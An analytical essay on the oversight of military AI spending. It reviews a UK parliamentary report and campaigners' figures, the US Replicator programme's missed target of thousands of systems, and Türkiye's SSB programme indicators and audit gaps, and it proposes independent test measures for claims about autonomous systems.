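The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) is mostly about how Britain could get more military AI. The committee concluded that Britain could have a first-class defence AI sector but that its current one was under-developed. It found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric and reality, and said staff too often treated AI as a novelty. Small firms struggled with complicated purchasing rules and getting security clearance for their staff. The committee also asked for better data management, digital infrastructure and training.

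Simona Soare of Lancaster University gave the committee reason for caution about the industry's growth, saying that fewer than one in five start-ups lasted four years or more. Two contractors estimated that the British military AI market would grow from £285 million in 2023 to £1.2 billion in 2028, or by about a third every year. The committee noted that there was little public research on the sector, and nobody knew how many of Britain's 3,713 AI companies worked on defence.

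The inquiry took oral evidence in February and March 2024, but the general election that July interrupted its work and the report did not appear until January 2025. Five of the 11 people who gave oral evidence worked for companies such as Anduril and Palantir, which have an interest in faster purchasing. Their complaints may still be right, and a retired air marshal and two researchers also described weaknesses. The committee left questions about lethal force to an earlier House of Lords inquiry, and neither inquiry was intended to establish whether a particular British system worked.

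By convention, ministers reply to such reports within two months. Since the committee's report, the ministry has created the three-month purchasing route and an office for small businesses, and half of the 26 suppliers on a £900 million contract framework for decision-support software are British small or medium-sized firms, according to CSIS. These measures address the committee's complaints about access fairly well.

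The ministry has made less progress on expertise. It now has a training course called "How to buy AI", but CSIS judges that current efforts can't match the amount of AI the ministry is about to buy. CSIS recommends basic training for all purchasing staff, because products increasingly contain AI without being labelled as AI. In its view, monitoring and retraining are too often optional extras in contracts. It wants every contract to set aside money for both and to specify in advance which signs should trigger retraining and who decides. It also recommends making the AI Model Arena permanent, because a testing service that might close can't be relied on to track a model through years of use.

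### Britain: what the campaigners say

Drone Wars UK objects to the scale of spending. Its summary of the Defence Investment Plan lists £5 billion for drones, over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The drone figure matches what ministers have announced. The AI figure is hard to reconcile with the plan's table, which lists about £3.6 billion for AI and autonomy combined over four years. The group also describes a rise in annual military spending from £54 billion in 2024 to £80 billion in 2029 as a 27% increase. The rise is 48% in cash terms, so the 27% figure can be right only if it is adjusted for inflation.

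The Digital Targeting Web deserves auditors' attention. In 2025, ministers promised more than £1 billion for it and a finished network in 2027. A higher figure elsewhere would not by itself prove an overrun, because the two sums may cover different periods. An independent test in 2027 should measure how quickly and accurately information passes through the network, including when parts of it fail.

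*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, says that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards threaten human control. The published record supports some of these concerns more strongly than others.

The concern about contractors has the strongest support. Even CSIS, which wants Britain to buy more military AI, describes the same dependence on suppliers for data, models and continued service. The concern about secrecy is too broad. Britain publishes far more about its budgets than most countries, including prices for many of its drone projects, but almost nothing about error rates or trial results.

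Calling the safeguards weak is only partly fair. The written rules in JSP 936 are strict, but many are still aims, and the ministry has not published how many systems comply. This does not show that any unsafe system is in use, but the ministry has given Parliament no way to confirm that none is.

### Replicator: thousands promised, hundreds delivered

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defense secretary, promised that a programme called Replicator would field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The stated quantity and deadline made this promise easier to check than most in this field. Hicks argued that China had more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States could respond with uncrewed systems cheap enough to lose.

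The Pentagon put about $500 million into the programme in fiscal 2024 and asked for a similar sum for 2025. To save time, it mostly chose products that firms were already making or developing. These included AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 loitering munition, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and small uncrewed boats. It also paid several companies for software to let vehicles from different makers work together.

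By the deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The Pentagon did not publish a full count by type, so outsiders can't calculate the exact shortfall. A lack of money alone doesn't explain it. A billion dollars would have allowed about $330,000 for each of 3,000 systems, which is generous for a small drone but not for a boat.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. Some were unfinished when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies. Reuters reported in summer 2025 that one uncrewed boat stalled during a Navy test off California and another ran into it.

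Hicks's defenders can reasonably reply that Replicator pushed the services to buy from newer firms and delivered hundreds of systems in two years, which is quick for the Pentagon. Britain's Watchkeeper, by comparison, took 13 years from order to full operation. But Hicks had justified Replicator by the need for large numbers, and a few hundred systems of several types would not last long in a war with China.

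Several organisations then took over parts of the work. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, inherited the original effort. A separate task force took on Replicator's second phase, defending bases against small drones. The Drone Dominance Program adopted the goal of large numbers of drones, but with much cheaper aircraft. It also has military operators fly the competing drones before the Pentagon places its orders, which is an improvement on choosing products that may not be finished.

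Reorganising a programme makes it harder to check. Replicator had a deadline and a target number of systems, but once its parts had moved to other offices, no one was clearly responsible for publishing a final account of what it bought, what each system cost and how many still worked a year later. Congress could require such an account whenever the Pentagon closes or renames a programme that missed a public target.

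### Türkiye: three programmes compared

Türkiye's annual programmes have set no comparable public deadline for swarms or autonomous aircraft, so the country has not missed one. The programmes can still be compared over time. The figures below come from press reports on them: haber.aero for 2025, Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense sector to focus on new tech in 2026* (2025) for 2026, and Anadolu Ajansı for 2027 and the 2025 results.

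| | For 2025 | For 2026 | For 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Three named projects; six new contracts under a research call | Nine projects continue | Eight continue, two start |
| Autonomy | Two named projects | No count reported | Three projects continue |
| Domestic content | Target 82%, result 82.3% | Target 83% | Target 84% |
| Exports | Target $7.3bn, result $10.1bn | Target $8bn | Target $11.5bn |
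| Turnover | Target $18.2bn, result $25bn | Target $20bn | Target $28bn |
| Employment | Target about 109,000, result "over 100,000" | Target 120,000 | Target about 138,000 |

Exports beat their 2025 target by 38% and turnover beat its target by 37%. Employment probably fell short of the 109,000 planned for the end of 2025, since SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, wrote in the SSB performance programme in January 2026 that the industry had nearly 100,000 employees. Officials had expected 99,000 a year earlier, so the workforce seems to have barely grown while exports rose sharply, but the government still raised the target.

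The research goals have become harder to track. The 2025 programme named three AI projects, YANKI, BİLRAD and BERAY, all on electronic warfare, where software learns to recognise and counter unfamiliar signals. It also named two projects on autonomy and communications, KAPTAN and Toraman (the swarm of air, land and sea vehicles). The reports on the next two programmes name no AI projects.

The three named AI projects and the six new contracts add up to nine, the number that continued in 2026. Officials may have reached the figure this way, but it could equally be a coincidence, since the six contracts may not all have involved AI. The number drops to eight in the 2027 programme. One project may have finished, or officials may have cancelled it, merged it with another or counted differently. There is no public confirmation that any of the five named projects has been completed. SSB still lists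 Toraman on its website, without results. The government could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a one-line outcome for every project that leaves the list.

### Who audits the Turkish money?

Türkiye's state audit office, Sayıştay (2025), gave both SSB and its Defence Industry Support Fund a clean opinion for 2024, meaning it found their financial statements accurate in all important respects. The auditors did not judge whether any particular project had produced useful equipment.

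Almost all of the money is in the fund, which spent about 171 billion lira in 2024, compared with 1 billion from SSB's own budget. The fund's income comes mainly from a share of several taxes, including income and corporation tax. Because the fund is outside the central budget law, the normal process for allocating and releasing public money does not apply to it. A committee chaired by the president decides how SSB uses the fund.

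SSB's *2026 Yılı Kurumsal Mali Durum ve Beklentiler Raporu* (2026) confirms that the budget parliament approves for SSB covers only administration. About three-quarters of the initial 1.5 billion lira for 2026 is for staff pay. Minutes published by TBMM (2025), the Turkish parliament, show that on 1 December 2025 its budget committee had SSB's budget, accounts and audit reports on the same agenda as those of eight other bodies, including the presidency and the intelligence agency. With nine bodies to cover in one day, the committee had little time to discuss drones.

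Sayıştay also reports that a 2004 security law prevents SSB from linking the budgets of fund projects to performance targets. This explains why SSB's performance programme has indicators for turnover and exports but none for research. The auditors noted that SSB had not finished identifying its risks and had no risk-management strategy. SSB's internal audit unit had five people, while the agency was running about 1,400 projects in 2025.

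SSB also has several roles that could conflict. It buys equipment, promotes exports and owns shares in some of its suppliers, including 45% of Turkish Aerospace Industries and 34% of STM, whose KARGU drones have flown in the swarm demonstrations. It also owns 15% of TRtest, a testing and certification company. These roles are a good reason for someone outside SSB to publish the test results, though they are not evidence that the tests are biased.

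Foreign customers provide some independent scrutiny, because an air force normally tries a drone before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Exports of $10.1 billion therefore suggest that much Turkish equipment is good value. They are weaker evidence of the quality of its AI, since buyers may want a reliable airframe, a low price or a supplier that attaches few political conditions.

### Why the usual figures mislead

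The number of continuing projects can fall because a project succeeds. If SSB finishes one AI project and puts its software into service, the number drops from nine to eight, whereas it stays at nine if every project runs two years late. A small study also counts the same as a large development programme.

An industry can have a high domestic-content rate and still depend heavily on imports. One that sells $20 billion of ammunition, vehicles and ships with 90% domestic content, and $5 billion of drones with 60%, would have an overall rate of 84%, exactly Türkiye's target. A drone with 98% domestic content by value could still be impossible to build if the remaining 2% is a foreign chip with no substitute. EVREN's user count is also a poor measure of progress, since it may include many people who only tried the free chatbot.

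Judging ministers by the number of aircraft they buy can favour the wrong purchase. With $15 million, an army can buy 300 drones at $50,000 each or 100 at $150,000 each. If each drone flies once under jamming, and 20% of the cheaper drones and 80% of the more expensive ones complete their missions, the larger fleet completes 60 missions and the smaller one 80.

### Measures that would help

| Claim | What would test it |
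|---|---|
| The aircraft is autonomous | How often an operator had to take over in 100 flying hours, with the link working and with it jammed |
| The software recognises vehicles | Missed vehicles, and false flags per hour over ordinary civilian traffic |
| The swarm is resilient | Share of the task completed after testers disable a fifth of the aircraft without warning |
| The system saves people | Everyone needed for a mission, including technicians and analysts |
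| Updates are fast | Days from the first report of a fault to a tested correction on nine-tenths of the fleet |
| The capability is sovereign | How many months the force could keep flying if each foreign supplier stopped |

Most of these need a comparison. If analysts using the software find 80 of 100 hidden vehicles in an hour and similar analysts without it find 75, the software has added five. The testers should also count mistakes in both groups, because a faster team that mistakes twice as many tractors for military vehicles may be worse.

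Someone who neither sells nor buys the equipment should choose the test conditions, because otherwise any measure can distort behaviour. For example, a firm paid to keep the number of operator takeovers low could tell operators not to intervene.

If a ministry fears that publishing trial results would help an enemy, it could delay publication by two years, or give the full results to a cleared parliamentary committee and tell the public only whether each programme met its standard. Officials have to set that standard before the trial, because afterwards they could choose one that the system had already met.
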